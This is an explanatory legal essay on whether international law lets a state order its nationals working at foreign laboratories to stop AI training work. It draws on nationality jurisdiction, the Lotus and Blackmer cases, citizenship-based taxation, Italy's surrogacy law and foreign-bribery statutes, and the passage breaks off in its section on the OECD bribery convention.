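# Can a State Order Its Citizens to Stop Working on AI Training Abroad?

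## What nationality jurisdiction is, and why it matters for AI projects abroad

A state that halts or limits large AI training runs can enforce that decision on its own soil. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and engineers measure its size by the number of elementary calculations it takes, called floating-point operations (FLOP). Other countries may still allow these runs, and some of the state's citizens may be working on them there for a foreign laboratory. The state has little power over the laboratory but more over its citizens, because international law lets a state make rules for its nationals wherever they are. Lawyers call this power nationality jurisdiction, or the active personality principle. The question is whether it extends to ordering an engineer abroad to stop work on an AI project or resign from it.

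The home state is the state that gives such an order, and the host state is the state where the engineer lives and works. A stop order is a binding order from the home state to a class of people or one named person to stop specified work.

In September 2026, US senators proposed restrictions on domestic AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently and renewed a call for a pause on advanced AI development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people who violate or circumvent the bill's pauses and prohibitions. For development abroad, it lists international agreements, coordination with allies, and policies such as export controls. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill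 would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were meanwhile working on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models.

Laboratories recruit across borders, so if a state halted AI training at home, some of its citizens would still be working on it abroad. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue that US laboratories can keep recruiting the world's best researchers if they vet staff according to risk. Each foreigner they recruit is another state's national working on a project abroad.

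In September 2026, China imposed exit bans on citizens whom the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Prior's *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (2026) reports that the rules can stop engineers, founders and specialists from leaving. Leading AI specialists need permission from Beijing even for short private trips, and the restrictions now extend to their spouses and children, according to Monitor's Slovenian report *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino*. Exit bans work on people who are still in the country, so ordering citizens already abroad to stop work involves a different part of the law.

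### Making law, applying it and compelling obedience

"Jurisdiction" covers three powers, and *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) gives their usual definitions. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is its authority to apply that law to persons or things, mainly through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to compel compliance.

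Suppose the home state's parliament forbids citizens to work on any training run above a set number of FLOP, anywhere in the world. The state prescribes when it passes this ban. It adjudicates when one of its courts tries an engineer who ignored the ban, and it enforces the ban when police arrest the engineer or officials seize the engineer's property.

Lawyers keep these powers apart because international law limits each of them differently, but in practice they overlap a little. Oxman (2007), in *Jurisdiction of States*, points out that even enacting a statute or delivering a summons can lead another government to protest, since both imply a threat of enforcement. A host state might therefore object to a stop order before anyone tried to punish an engineer for disobeying it.

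### The accepted grounds for making law

No general treaty on jurisdiction exists. The rules come from custom, meaning what states do in the belief that the law allows or requires it. Ryngaert, in *International jurisdiction law*, identifies five main grounds on which states may prescribe:

- Territory: a state may make law for people, property and activities within its borders.
- Nationality: a state may make law for its own nationals, at home or abroad.
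- Protection of vital interests: a state may make law against certain foreign conduct that threatens its security or basic functions of government.
- Nationality of the victim, or passive personality: a state may, more controversially, make law against conduct abroad that injures its nationals.
- Universality: any state may make law against certain crimes of concern to all states, such as genocide and torture, whoever commits them and wherever they occur.

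Some lists also include effects jurisdiction, which lets a state regulate foreign conduct that has substantial consequences on its territory. Other lists include it under a broad reading of territorial jurisdiction. Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, notes that states tend to invoke it in commercial disputes, especially over competition law, and that they disagree on its exact contents.

A home state that feared a dangerous model could try to base jurisdiction on its vital interests (the protective principle) or on the model's effects. Either argument, if it succeeded, would cover engineers of every nationality. But the protective principle has a narrow core. The text reproduced in H2O's online casebook entry *United States v. Campbell* gives examples such as espionage, counterfeiting and the murder of officials. Training a model under an ordinary employment contract looks unlike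 any of these, and Kamminga considers the principle an uncertain basis because its conditions are poorly defined. Nationality is easier to establish because the home state has to show only that the engineer is its national, not that the training run threatens it.

### The definition in section 410

The clearest short definition of nationality jurisdiction is in section 410 of the Restatement (Fourth) of US Foreign Relations Law, published in 2018. Under that section, international law recognises that a state may prescribe law for "the conduct, interests, status, and relations of its nationals outside its territory". The Restatements are the work of the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and scholars. They set out existing law but do not bind courts. The ALI Adviser's *FRLUS Proposed TOC* (2024) lists section 410 as "active personality", and an online casebook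 reproduces the section's wording beside the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Walczak* (1986).

An engineer's daily work is conduct, so a rule against it falls within the ordinary meaning of the definition. An order to resign also affects a relation, the one between employee and employer. The definition does not limit the power to criminal law, serious wrongs, or acts that the host state also forbids.

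Many states limit their use of nationality jurisdiction. Some use it only for serious offences, and others require double criminality, meaning that the conduct must be an offence both in the home state and where it took place. A double-criminality rule would block most stop orders, since the host state presumably allows the project. But Ryngaert finds no indication that international law requires either limit, so a state that adopted one could also drop it.

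The American Law Institute's previous version, the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, also recognised jurisdiction over nationals abroad, but set a broader limit on it. Section 403 barred a state from prescribing law where doing so would be unreasonable, even if the state had a recognised ground for jurisdiction. The test meant weighing one state's interests against another's, and a host state could have used it against a stop order. The Fourth Restatement treats reasonableness as a way of interpreting US statutes, because its drafters found too little state practice to support case-by-case balancing as a rule of international law. Ryngaert agrees with them about the practice, but argues that general principles such as proportionality, non-intervention and the ban on abuse of rights may still restrain a state. If he is right, a stop order could have a basis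 in section 410 and still be unlawful.

### What the Lotus judgment decided

Much of the modern argument about jurisdiction starts from the *Lotus* case. On 2 August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* and the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* collided on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, and prosecuted him for manslaughter. France and Turkey took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. France argued that Turkey needed a rule giving it jurisdiction, while Turkey argued that it could proceed unless a rule forbade it.

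Turkey won in 1927 on the President's casting vote after the judges split six to six, as the American judge Moore recorded in *Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore*.

The Court distinguished enforcing law from making it. In the text that WorldCourts reproduces, the judges held that a state may not use its power "in any form" on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. But they held that international law leaves a state "a wide measure of discretion" to apply its laws, from home, to acts abroad, and that specific prohibitions limit this discretion only in certain cases.

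The more permissive half of the judgment has lost support. Kamminga accepts the ban on enforcement abroad as current law but finds that state practice does not support a general freedom to prescribe, and that a state needs a sufficient connection to the person or event. Ryngaert likewise finds that states look for a ground that permits them to act. Serdy (2026) thinks the Court decided the case correctly but concedes that the judgment now meets near-universal disapproval. In his view, much of the hostility concerns the broad principle that international law permits whatever it does not prohibit, and one can defend the result without that principle.

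This quarrel matters less for a stop order, because a home state can claim the power under either theory. The judges also described the stricter theory, under which criminal law stops at the border unless a special rule extends it, and they gave jurisdiction over nationals as an example of an accepted exception. They made this remark in passing, since Turkey was prosecuting a Frenchman, not one of its own nationals. Later treaties also support jurisdiction over nationals. Serdy recounts that states reversed the *Lotus* result for collisions by reserving criminal jurisdiction to the flag state of the ship on which the accused serves and the accused's own state of nationality.

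The strict part of the judgment would cause difficulty for a home state. The state may issue a stop order at home, but it may not send officers to the laboratory abroad to enforce it. Oxman states the rule for arrests, which is that a state's agents may not seize a person or property in another state's territory without that state's consent.

### Permission, authority and effect

Arguments about stop orders often mix three separate questions: whether international law permits the order, whether the home state's law authorises it, and whether the state can make it work.

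International limits on jurisdiction concern what states owe each other, so the host state has a legal complaint if the home state exceeds them. Even when the home state stays within its jurisdiction, it needs an official or agency with the power to act. International law does not grant that power because, as Oxman explains, a state's own law defines the powers of its organs.

International law would allow Congress to regulate Americans' work abroad, but American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within US territory unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. The release summary for the Sanders bill refers to penalties for "any person or entity", and wording that general would probably not be enough by itself to make a statute apply overseas. Congress could therefore pause every large training run in the country without restricting an American who works in a foreign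 laboratory. Conversely, if Congress clearly tells the courts to apply a statute that breaks international law, they must apply it, and the United States is responsible to other states for the breach.

An order may pass both legal tests and still change nothing. Whether it would make a difference is a question of fact, which interpreting section 410 cannot settle. Ryngaert warns that rules for conduct abroad can remain ineffective unless other states cooperate. An engineer with no property in the home state and no plan to return may ignore the order, and the laboratory may find it easy to replace one who obeys.

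### Four engineers

Suppose four engineers work on the same team at a laboratory in the host state. The home state has banned work on training runs above a certain size and sends all four the same stop order.

The sole national holds only the home state's nationality and moved abroad for the job. Permission under international law is easy to establish in this case, because section 410 describes exactly this person. The difficult questions are whether the home state's law authorises the order, what rights the engineer can raise against it, and how anyone would enforce it.

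The dual national is a hard case. This engineer was born in the host state, has always lived there, and also holds the home state's nationality, perhaps through a parent. The wording of section 410 covers this engineer too. But the host state sees one of its own citizens taking orders from a foreign government while working in the country of their birth. Oxman notes that dual nationality already causes trouble over military service, and that international law bears on whether one state must accept another's claim that a person is its national.

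A permanent resident has the right to live in the home state but is a citizen of a third country. Section 410 covers nationals and does not mention residents. Oxman observes that states sometimes use residence in place of nationality, particularly in private law, in tax and in dealing with immigrants. Forbidding a resident to do a job in another country goes much further than these uses, so this case is also hard.

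The former citizen is an engineer who has renounced their nationality, meaning they gave it up formally and voluntarily. The law seems clearly to favour the engineer for work done after renunciation, because a state cannot rely on nationality to govern someone who is no longer its national. It would need another ground, such as the protective principle. The case is harder if the engineer broke the rule while still a citizen, or renounced on the day the stop order arrived.

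## Why a state may make law for its citizens abroad

Section 410 states the rule that a state may make law for its nationals abroad but gives no reason for it, and the reason affects what a stop order can cover. If states hold this power only so that a murderer cannot escape trial by going home, it does little to support an order to stop engineering work that the host state allows. If they hold it because citizens help to write the laws that bind them, it could cover almost any subject. Mégret (2020), in *Do Not Do Abroad What You Would Not Do at Home?*, counts nationality jurisdiction among the least understood forms of criminal jurisdiction over conduct abroad. His examples include sexual offences against minors and bribery of foreign officials, and the same reason may not justify both.

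Writers have defended a state's power to make law for its citizens abroad on five main grounds: the citizen's allegiance, the benefits of citizenship, the citizen's vote, the need to prevent impunity, and the home state's responsibility for harm its nationals do. Di Martino (2025), in *Transnational Surrogacy, Active Nationality Principle, and the Legitimacy of (Transnational) Criminal Law*, argues that such grounds jointly support the active nationality principle, so refuting one does not refute the principle. That seems right, but the combined grounds can justify an order to stop work only if at least one of them extends to work that is lawful where the engineer does it.

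### Allegiance and the case of Harry Blackmer

The traditional justification is that citizens owe allegiance to their state. Allegiance is a personal bond, so it continues when a citizen goes abroad. It includes a duty to obey the laws that the state makes for citizens abroad, so the state may pass such laws and punish citizens who break them.

In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the US Supreme Court applied this reasoning to Harry Blackmer, a US citizen who had moved to France in 1924 and lived in Paris. US prosecutors wanted him as a witness in a criminal trial in Washington, and in 1926 Congress passed the Walsh Act, mainly to compel his return. The Act let a judge issue a subpoena, an order to appear as a witness, to a citizen abroad. A US consul would deliver it in person and offer the witness travel expenses. If the witness stayed away, the court could order him to show why it should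 not punish him for contempt, and could seize his property in the United States in the meantime. The maximum fine for contempt was $100,000.

Blackmer received two subpoenas for different dates and obeyed neither. The trial court found him in contempt twice, fined him $30,000 plus costs each time, and ordered payment from the property it had seized. His lawyers argued that the United States could not exercise judicial power in another country without a treaty, that consuls had no authority to serve the papers, and that the court could not judge him in his absence.

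The Supreme Court upheld both fines. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that Blackmer was still a citizen, so he owed allegiance and had to obey the laws that Congress applied to him in France. Congress could tax him while he lived there and punish him for what he did there. It could also require an absent citizen to come home "whenever the public interest requires it", and penalise a refusal. Giving evidence when properly summoned was one of a citizen's duties, and Congress could set a penalty for neglecting it. The Court treated the case as a question of what US law required of a US citizen, not of international law. Delivering the summons in Paris did not violate any right of France. The Constitution required notice and a chance to be heard, and the Act provided for both.

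Much in this judgment would help a government lawyer draft a stop order. It lets the legislature define a citizen's duties, accepts notice served abroad, and allows the state to collect from property at home. The Court's language is broad enough to cover an order to stop private work for a foreign employer, but the case concerned a citizen's duty to the home state's own courts, which is very different.

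Allegiance has also lost much of its support among criminal lawyers. Di Martino considers it perhaps the most objectionable of the usual explanations, because a general duty of loyalty and obedience suits the subjects of an absolute ruler. He gives the Nazi and Fascist regimes as examples. Allegiance also sets no limit on what conduct abroad a state may punish. The Supreme Court of Canada observed in *R v Hape* (2007) that Parliament could use nationality to make it a crime for Canadians to smoke in the streets of Paris.

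A defender can answer the Paris example in two ways. The first, which di Martino gives, is that the fault in such a law lies in what it forbids, and that the citizen has some protection anyway, since the home state cannot enforce its law on foreign soil and the host state can refuse extradition. The second is to limit allegiance to a few civic duties, such as giving evidence or serving in the army. This narrower version is easier to defend, but turning down work at a foreign laboratory is not a traditional civic duty. A legislature could create that duty by statute, but it would need a reason other than allegiance.

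### Protection in exchange for obedience

A citizen abroad can carry the state's passport, ask its consulate for help and go home at any time. Under the benefit argument, a person who accepts these advantages owes something in return, including obedience to the state's laws. Neil Boister, a scholar of transnational criminal law whom di Martino quotes, reports that civil-law countries rely partly on this reasoning, along with allegiance and the damage a citizen's conduct may do to the state's reputation.

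Paul Arnell defended nationality jurisdiction in a 2008 article with a more modern version of the exchange. As di Martino describes it, the state guarantees its citizens a framework of civil and political rights, and this encourages them to meet their responsibilities. Arnell also thinks a trial at home can help the accused, who may get protections there that courts where they acted would not give them.

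But some citizens receive very little from their state. Chehtman (2007) argues that nationality is not a sound moral basis for punishing someone. In later work he objects that it is a formal status which may not match any real relationship with the state, and that residence is better evidence of a real tie. Di Martino replies that residence varies just as much, from a student permit to a permanent home, and that a state can consider both nationality and residence. If an accused person's real ties are thin, he wants prosecutors and judges to hold back, so an engineer who emigrated as a baby would have to rely on their restraint.

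A citizen's debt for benefits also has some limit, so the argument fits tax better, where a state asks for money and can adjust the amount. Under a stop order, an engineer may lose a job and perhaps a career in return for consular services the engineer has never used. The argument can show that the engineer owes the state something, but it takes a further argument to show that the engineer owes obedience to a stop order.

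### The citizen's vote

In *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, Criddle (2024) criticizes most lawmaking across borders but exempts laws that a state applies to its own nationals. His argument rests on self-determination, the right of a people to choose the laws and institutions that govern it. A state violates this right when it imposes its law on a foreign people who had no part in making it. Nationals abroad, however, still belong to the people that made the law. In Criddle's view, a people is governing itself when the United States punishes its own citizens for bribing foreign officials, or when Japan punishes Japanese citizens for robbery committed overseas.

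He adds the condition that expatriates must have the full political rights of citizens. A state cannot use the argument against its expatriates if it takes away their vote when they emigrate, or if its citizens have no real vote anywhere. China holds no competitive national elections, so it would need some other ground for ordering Chinese engineers to stop working at a laboratory in California.

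The host state might object that its own people have chosen to allow large training runs, and that a foreign stop order undermines their choice by removing staff. Criddle answers that a people's right to decide its own laws does not include an exclusive right to decide which laws govern foreigners, even those inside its borders. Di Martino addresses a similar complaint about fertility clinics. Foreign clinics may lose some customers because of a ban at home, but he treats this as a commercial effect that does not infringe the host state's sovereignty. By the same reasoning, a laboratory's loss of an engineer does not legally wrong its government.

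This ground supports a ban on AI work better than the previous two, because voters can legislate on computing as readily as on robbery. It is strongest when voters also ban themselves from working on large training runs at home, since they then share the burden they impose on citizens overseas. If the ban left domestic laboratories alone and restricted only the few thousand citizens who work abroad, those citizens could vote against it but would have little hope of winning. Even a fair vote cannot show that the conduct deserves punishment, because majorities can pass foolish or cruel laws, such as a ban on their citizens smoking in Paris.

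### Preventing impunity

Many states refuse to extradite their own nationals. If a citizen of one of these states commits a murder abroad and flees home, the state where the killing took place cannot reach the suspect, and there may be no trial unless the home state can hold one itself. Nationality jurisdiction allows the home state to try its citizen for a crime committed abroad.

Chehtman answers that a power to refuse extradition and a power to punish are logically separate. If a duty not to extradite were enough to create a power to punish, the state could punish any suspect it had to keep, including a foreigner, and nationality would play no real part in the argument. Di Martino, who quotes Chehtman's later work on this point, agrees that the two powers are separate. He treats the refusal to extradite as a condition that some states attach to the use of their jurisdiction, which must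 be justified on other grounds.

The outcome of this exchange hardly matters for a stop order. The impunity argument depends on there being a crime to punish, and di Martino concedes that it loses its relevance where the host state does not treat the act as a crime, or specifically authorises it. An engineer at a lawful laboratory is not escaping justice. The argument therefore supports home trials for offences that both states recognise, but not a ban on AI work that only the home state has adopted.

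### Double criminality

Many states build that limit into their general law by requiring double criminality. The Swiss Institute of Comparative Law (ISDC 2017) compared 20 legal systems and described two ways of handling offences abroad. A state may apply all of its criminal law to its citizens overseas, possibly subject to double criminality, or it may limit its criminal law to its own territory and make exceptions for listed offences.

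States have several reasons for the requirement. It gives people fair notice, since someone living abroad will usually look to local law to learn what is forbidden. It avoids punishing a choice that the host state has deliberately left open to people on its territory. It also makes evidence easier to obtain, because police and courts in the host state are more willing to collect it when they regard the conduct as a crime.

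The double criminality test compares the conditions of offences as well as their names. One state may punish only commercial surrogacy while another also punishes unpaid surrogacy, so an unpaid arrangement would be a crime only in the second. Similarly, suppose the home state bans all AI training runs above a certain number of FLOP, while the host state allows them under licence. An engineer on a licensed run commits no offence in the host state, so double criminality blocks a prosecution at home. If the laboratory hides an unlicensed run and the host state punishes staff who knowingly take part, the home state can prosecute those staff.

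The exceptions to double criminality mostly concern grave harm to people whom local law may fail to protect. The Council of Europe's 2007 convention on the sexual abuse of children requires member states to drop double criminality when they prosecute their nationals for several of its offences. Its 2011 convention on violence against women has a similar requirement for sexual violence, forced marriage, female genital mutilation, and forced abortion or sterilisation, although states may enter a reservation. In each case the states concerned had agreed that the conduct was wrong wherever it happened, and no comparable agreement covers training large AI models.

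A stop order would remove most of the concern about fair notice, because an engineer who receives a personal order from the home state knows exactly what it forbids. The host state could still object that the order fails to respect the host state's own choices.

### Responsibility for harm done by nationals

The last ground is the harm a citizen can do to others. States owe one another a duty to prevent serious cross-border harm from activities on their territory. A state's nationals can also do serious harm while abroad, and their home state can often influence them through its law. It should therefore be free to restrain them, and on a stronger version of the argument it has a duty to do so.

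The stronger version goes beyond settled law. The existing duty falls mainly on the state that controls the place, which for a foreign laboratory is the host state. Di Martino accepts that it is controversial whether human rights law obliges a state to protect people outside its jurisdiction from its own nationals, but he thinks a state can make law for its citizens abroad without such an obligation. In his view, a political community may decide as a matter of policy that its members should not exploit vulnerable people abroad, and may punish those who do, especially where local authorities are unable or unwilling to act. Ryngaert goes further, arguing in a 2020 book that Criddle cites that states can use jurisdiction over foreign conduct to serve the common interest.

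This ground fits AI better than impunity does, because it does not depend on what the host state has criminalized. It is also harder to satisfy than the ground based on the vote, because the home state has to identify a harm. Italy's surrogacy law is a test case for how serious and how widely accepted that harm has to be.

### Italy's law on surrogacy abroad

Since 2004 Italy has punished anyone who carries out, organises or advertises surrogacy, in which a woman carries a child for someone else. The penalty is three months to two years in prison and a fine of €600,000 to €1 million. Couples went to countries where surrogacy is lawful and then asked Italian authorities to recognise the child as theirs. Italian courts could already try some of these cases, but the general rules on crimes committed abroad required the Minister of Justice to request prosecution. Lawyers also disputed how far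 double criminality applied, the requirement that an act be a crime in both countries.

Law No. 169 of 4 November 2024 provides that Italian citizens who commit the acts abroad "are punished according to Italian law". Di Martino explains that this removes the procedural obstacles and, on the common reading, any need for double criminality. An Italian can therefore be prosecuted for an arrangement that doctors, lawyers and officials in the host state treated as legal.

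Italy's ban on its citizens using surrogacy abroad is the closest moral comparison for a stop order, because surrogacy and AI training are both lawful in many places and reasonable people disagree about them. Bribery and child abuse, by contrast, are crimes almost everywhere. If Italy's law is legitimate, a host state's permission is not enough by itself to make a ban on AI work there illegitimate.

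Di Martino defends the law's legitimacy but leaves open whether it was wise. He argues that Italy binds only its own citizens, not clinics, surrogate mothers or other foreigners, so it does not impose its moral judgement on anyone outside the Italian community. Legislators saw surrogacy as a violation of human dignity, and he finds that view reasonable enough for a community to adopt even if others reject it. His central test is how important the protected interest is. He argues that belonging to a community commits citizens to its highest values wherever they go, but that this commitment weakens as the offence becomes less serious. He also requires the protected value to be compatible with international human rights standards.

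He adds that the penalty is the usual sign of rank. The Italian law fits this theory poorly. Its maximum prison term is two years, which he notes is too low for Italy to prosecute a foreigner for surrogacy abroad under its general rules. The fine is very large, but the prison term hardly suggests that the law protects one of the community's highest values. The Sanders bill's maximum of 20 years would rank its ban on AI development much higher. But legislatures choose penalties, so a state could raise the apparent rank of any interest by threatening a longer sentence. The penalty shows how strongly a legislature feels about an interest, but the state still has to explain why the interest matters that much.

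His defence also relies on much of a surrogacy case taking place in Italy, and an engineer's case may have no similar link to the home state. The couples typically live in Italy, use agencies that operate there illegally, travel abroad to avoid the ban, and come back to claim parental rights under Italian law. An engineer who has lived in the host state for ten years and asks nothing of the home state has no such connection. The comparison is closer for an engineer who worked on large training runs at home, moved abroad when the ban took effect, and plans to return once the model is finished.

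### Does risk that crosses borders meet the critics' standard?

Critics of nationality jurisdiction say a state must show that the conduct is its business. The philosopher Antony Duff, whose theory di Martino examines, sees criminal law as the way a political community calls people to account for wrongs within its shared life. On this view, a rape in Poland is a terrible wrong, but it is for the Polish community to call the rapist to account, even if the rapist is English. Chehtman bases the right to punish on the security and dignity that people gain from having criminal law in force where they live. A robbery abroad does not affect that security for people in the robber's home state, so he would deny that state the power to punish it.

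Di Martino replies to both that a crime abroad can affect people at home. Neighbours of someone who committed rape abroad and then returned to England want assurance that the law will hold him to account. A robbery in Germany by someone tied to the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, might lead to retaliation in Italy. Di Martino thinks that whether a foreign crime weakens security at home is a question of fact to settle case by case.

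On that question, a ban on dangerous AI work may be easier to defend than the surrogacy law. A birth in a foreign clinic does not endanger people in Italy, but an AI model that helps attackers break into computer networks could endanger people in any country, including the engineer's own, and copies of it can cross borders in minutes. If the home state can prove a serious risk of this kind, it meets the main requirement of Chehtman's theory, and it can answer Duff's by arguing that the danger falls on its own community.

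Proving the danger is harder, because a training run can exceed a FLOP limit and still produce something harmless. The engineer's own part matters too, since criminal law punishes people for what they do and intend. Designing the training method is different from testing the model for dangerous abilities, and a tester's departure might even increase the risk. The host state may also have examined the same project and imposed safeguards that it considers sufficient. If the home state simply asserted a danger, its citizens would risk prison over a disagreement between regulators.

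If the danger justifies the ban, it justifies it for every engineer on the team, whatever passport they hold, so nationality seems irrelevant. This difficulty resembles the one about extradition. The best reply is that the danger gives the state a reason to act, while nationality limits whom it may act against. Italy's legislators similarly regarded surrogacy as wrong for everyone, but Di Martino suggests they confined the law to Italians out of respect for other states. A stop order for nationals alone would leave much of the danger in place, but it would interfere less with the host state than an order to the whole team.

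Duff and Chehtman write about punishment, so their objections apply less strongly to an order that carries only a civil penalty or the loss of a professional licence. Such an order restricts the engineer's future work without condemning the engineer as a wrongdoer. Their objections apply fully if disobedience can lead to prison.

Climate change offers a rough precedent, since emissions in one country harm others. Ireland-Piper (2026), in *Extraterritoriality, Climate Change, and National Security*, answers Criddle by defending laws that reach across borders to address climate change and national security. Criddle doubts that such laws are strictly necessary, and observes that states tend to legislate for people abroad after failing to win international support for their preferred policies. He makes an exception for laws that carry out rules the people of the other state have accepted by treaty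 or custom. Climate policy can build on such treaties. If the home and host states joined a treaty that limited training runs, a stop order would enforce a rule both had accepted, and the host state could no longer object that the home state was imposing its own view of the risk.

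## Taxing citizens abroad and punishing them for foreign bribery

Without a treaty on training runs, a home state would have to defend a stop order by pointing to laws that already bind citizens abroad. Lawyers often cite the US income tax, which applies to American citizens wherever they live, and the laws against bribing foreign officials. The tax shows that a state can make demands of citizens who have little connection with home. The bribery laws show that a state can forbid conduct abroad and imprison citizens for it. But neither the tax nor the bribery laws ban ordinary paid work that the host state allows.

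### Cook v. Tait

In *Cook v. Tait* (1923), the federal district court in Maryland recorded that Cook, an American, had lived in Mexico since 1890 and drew his entire income from property there. Tait, a US tax collector, demanded a tax return under the Revenue Act of 1921. Cook filed one under protest, and Tait's office assessed a tax of $1,193.38. Cook paid the first instalment of $298.34 and sued to get it back.

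Cook's lawyers argued that a state's power to tax ends at its border, and that both Cook and his property were beyond it. They added that citizenship by birth is not a privilege granted by Congress, so Congress cannot tax it as one. They also thought the tax would undermine Mexico's sovereignty.

The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Cook v. Tait* (1924). Justice McKenna relied mainly on earlier cases about a tax on foreign-built yachts, from which he took the principle that government "by its very nature benefits the citizen and his property wherever found". The power to tax therefore came from the relation between citizen and state, wherever the citizen lived or owned property. McKenna did not ask what the United States had actually done for Cook in more than thirty years.

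A later taxpayer, who held an official certificate stating that he had lost his US nationality, argued that he owed no tax for a period in which the government owed him no protection. The court applied the same presumption of benefit, in a passage reproduced by the Isaac Brock Society (2013), a campaigning blog for Americans abroad. Courts therefore assume the benefit, and citizens cannot escape the tax by showing that they never received it.

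*Cook* is strong evidence that a citizen's connection to the state survives long absence. Decades abroad and an entirely foreign income did not release Cook from his obligations, so an engineer who has spent ten years in the host state could not rely on absence alone. The case is weaker evidence about international law, because McKenna answered Cook's international law argument with American cases. The conduct of other governments is better evidence on that point. Dozens of host states have accepted the "saving clause" that US tax treaties normally contain. This clause lets the United States go on taxing its citizens largely as if the treaty did not exist.

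The government's lawyer, Solicitor General Beck, made an argument that would help a home state more than the judgment does. He told the Court that a foreign resident who obeys his own sovereign subverts the host's sovereignty only if the two sovereigns' commands conflict. A host state that merely allows AI work has given no command, so an engineer who resigns obeys both states. The Court did not adopt this test, which is broad enough to let a home state forbid its citizens abroad almost any job that the host state does not make compulsory.

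### What an American abroad owes in 2026

The United States and Eritrea are the only countries that tax worldwide income on the basis of citizenship, according to the accounting firm KPMG (2024). American law reduces the tax mainly by letting citizens who live abroad exclude a fixed amount of foreign earnings and claim a credit for income tax paid to the host state.

For 2026, the exclusion is the lesser of a person's foreign earnings and $132,900, according to the IRS's *Figuring the foreign earned income exclusion*. To qualify, a citizen must be a genuine resident of a foreign country or spend 330 full days abroad in a twelve-month period. The citizen must also file a US return, even if the exclusion covers all their income. A single person can subtract a standard deduction of $16,100 from any remaining income, as KPMG (2025) reported.

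Suppose an American engineer who files as single earns $200,000 in 2026 at a foreign laboratory, qualifies for the exclusion for the whole year and has no other income. The exclusion leaves $67,100, and the standard deduction reduces that to $51,000. US law taxes the remainder at the rates that would apply if the excluded income were taxed first, so all of it falls in the 24 per cent band. The US tax before credits is $12,240.

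Whether the engineer pays this US tax depends on the host state. If the host state has no income tax, as in the United Arab Emirates, the engineer owes the full $12,240. If the host state taxes the salary at 30 per cent, the engineer pays $60,000 there. About $20,130 of that relates to the income left after the exclusion. Because this is more than the US tax on that income, the credit reduces the US bill to zero, though the engineer must still file the US paperwork.

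### Foreign banks as informants

A US citizen in Mexico City could once leave an account off a tax return with little risk that the US government would notice. Congress changed this in 2010 with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA). Foreign banks must identify and report US taxpayers' accounts or lose 30 per cent of certain payments from the United States. Many host governments then signed agreements that let their banks comply, often by reporting through the local tax authority.

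The United States enforced its tax reporting rules abroad by pressuring banks that needed access to American markets and getting the consent of the governments that regulate those banks. It did not send officers abroad. Foreign banks often refuse American customers because of the rules, according to International Living's *Could Congress End Double Taxation for Expats*.

A duty that seems unenforceable when a legislature creates it can become enforceable later if the state finds an intermediary with something to lose. But Congress passed FATCA 86 years after *Cook*, and a training run lasts months, so enforcement that took this long to develop would come too late to stop one.

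### How Eritrea collected its tax

Eritrea taxes its citizens abroad 2 per cent of their income. The New Statesman (2013) described the case of "Mr. K", who left Eritrea in 2000 and settled in Britain. When his parents tried to renew the licence of their import-export business in 2007, the authorities told them that their son must first pay the tax. He refused, and his parents renounced him as a member of the family to get the licence.

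The magazine reported that the UN Security Council had condemned the tax and demanded that Eritrea end it. The text of resolution 2023, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council, by Vote of 13 in Favour, Adopts Resolution Reinforcing Sanctions* (2011), is narrower. The Council condemned Eritrea's use of the money to destabilise the region and break sanctions, including by arming opposition groups. It also decided that Eritrea must stop collecting taxes abroad through "extortion, threats of violence, fraud and other illicit means", but it did not deny that Eritrea may tax its nationals.

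China and Russia abstained, and Russia's representative objected to bringing the diaspora into the resolution. The Council was dealing with what it saw as a threat to peace, so its decision is not a general ruling on jurisdiction. Even so, it shows that a state can break the law in how it uses an accepted power over its citizens. The Council told other states to hold to account anyone on their territory who used the banned methods for Eritrea. A home state that withheld a family's business licence until an engineer resigned would be copying the practice in Mr. K's case.

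### Proposals to tax by residence

Some American politicians want to end the system that *Cook* upheld. Donald Trump promised during the 2024 campaign to end double taxation of Americans abroad. On 18 December 2024, Representative Darin LaHood introduced a bill to let them choose taxation by residence while keeping their citizenship. The National (2024) reported that those who did so would pay no US tax on foreign income but would still pay it on American property, investments and retirement income. People worth more than $13.61 million would pay a departure tax when they switched.

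The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Congress had never considered it, according to EY's *US may consider legislation that would provide relief from federal taxation* (2025). As of mid-2026, no one had reintroduced it and there was no official estimate of its cost, according to *Residence-Based Taxation for Americans Abroad*, a page from Greenback Tax Services, which prepares expatriates' tax returns.

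If Congress passed such a bill, it would be choosing not to use a power that it could use again later, not conceding that the tax had been unlawful. The slow progress matters more for Criddle's argument from the citizen's vote. International Living attributes the delay to the fact that Americans abroad vote in so many different states and districts that they rarely have much influence in any of them.

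### The bribery convention

Unlike a tax, a bribery law forbids conduct. The United States passed the first major law against bribing foreign officials, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), in 1977, after more than 400 American companies had admitted to questionable or illegal payments. In the words of the House Commerce Committee (1998), the United States was "virtually alone" in having such a law for twenty years. American firms complained that foreign rivals could still pay bribes, and some governments let companies claim bribes as tax deductions.

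American lobbying led to the OECD's *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (1997), which 33 countries signed that December. The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies. Each party must make it a crime to bribe a foreign official for business advantage.

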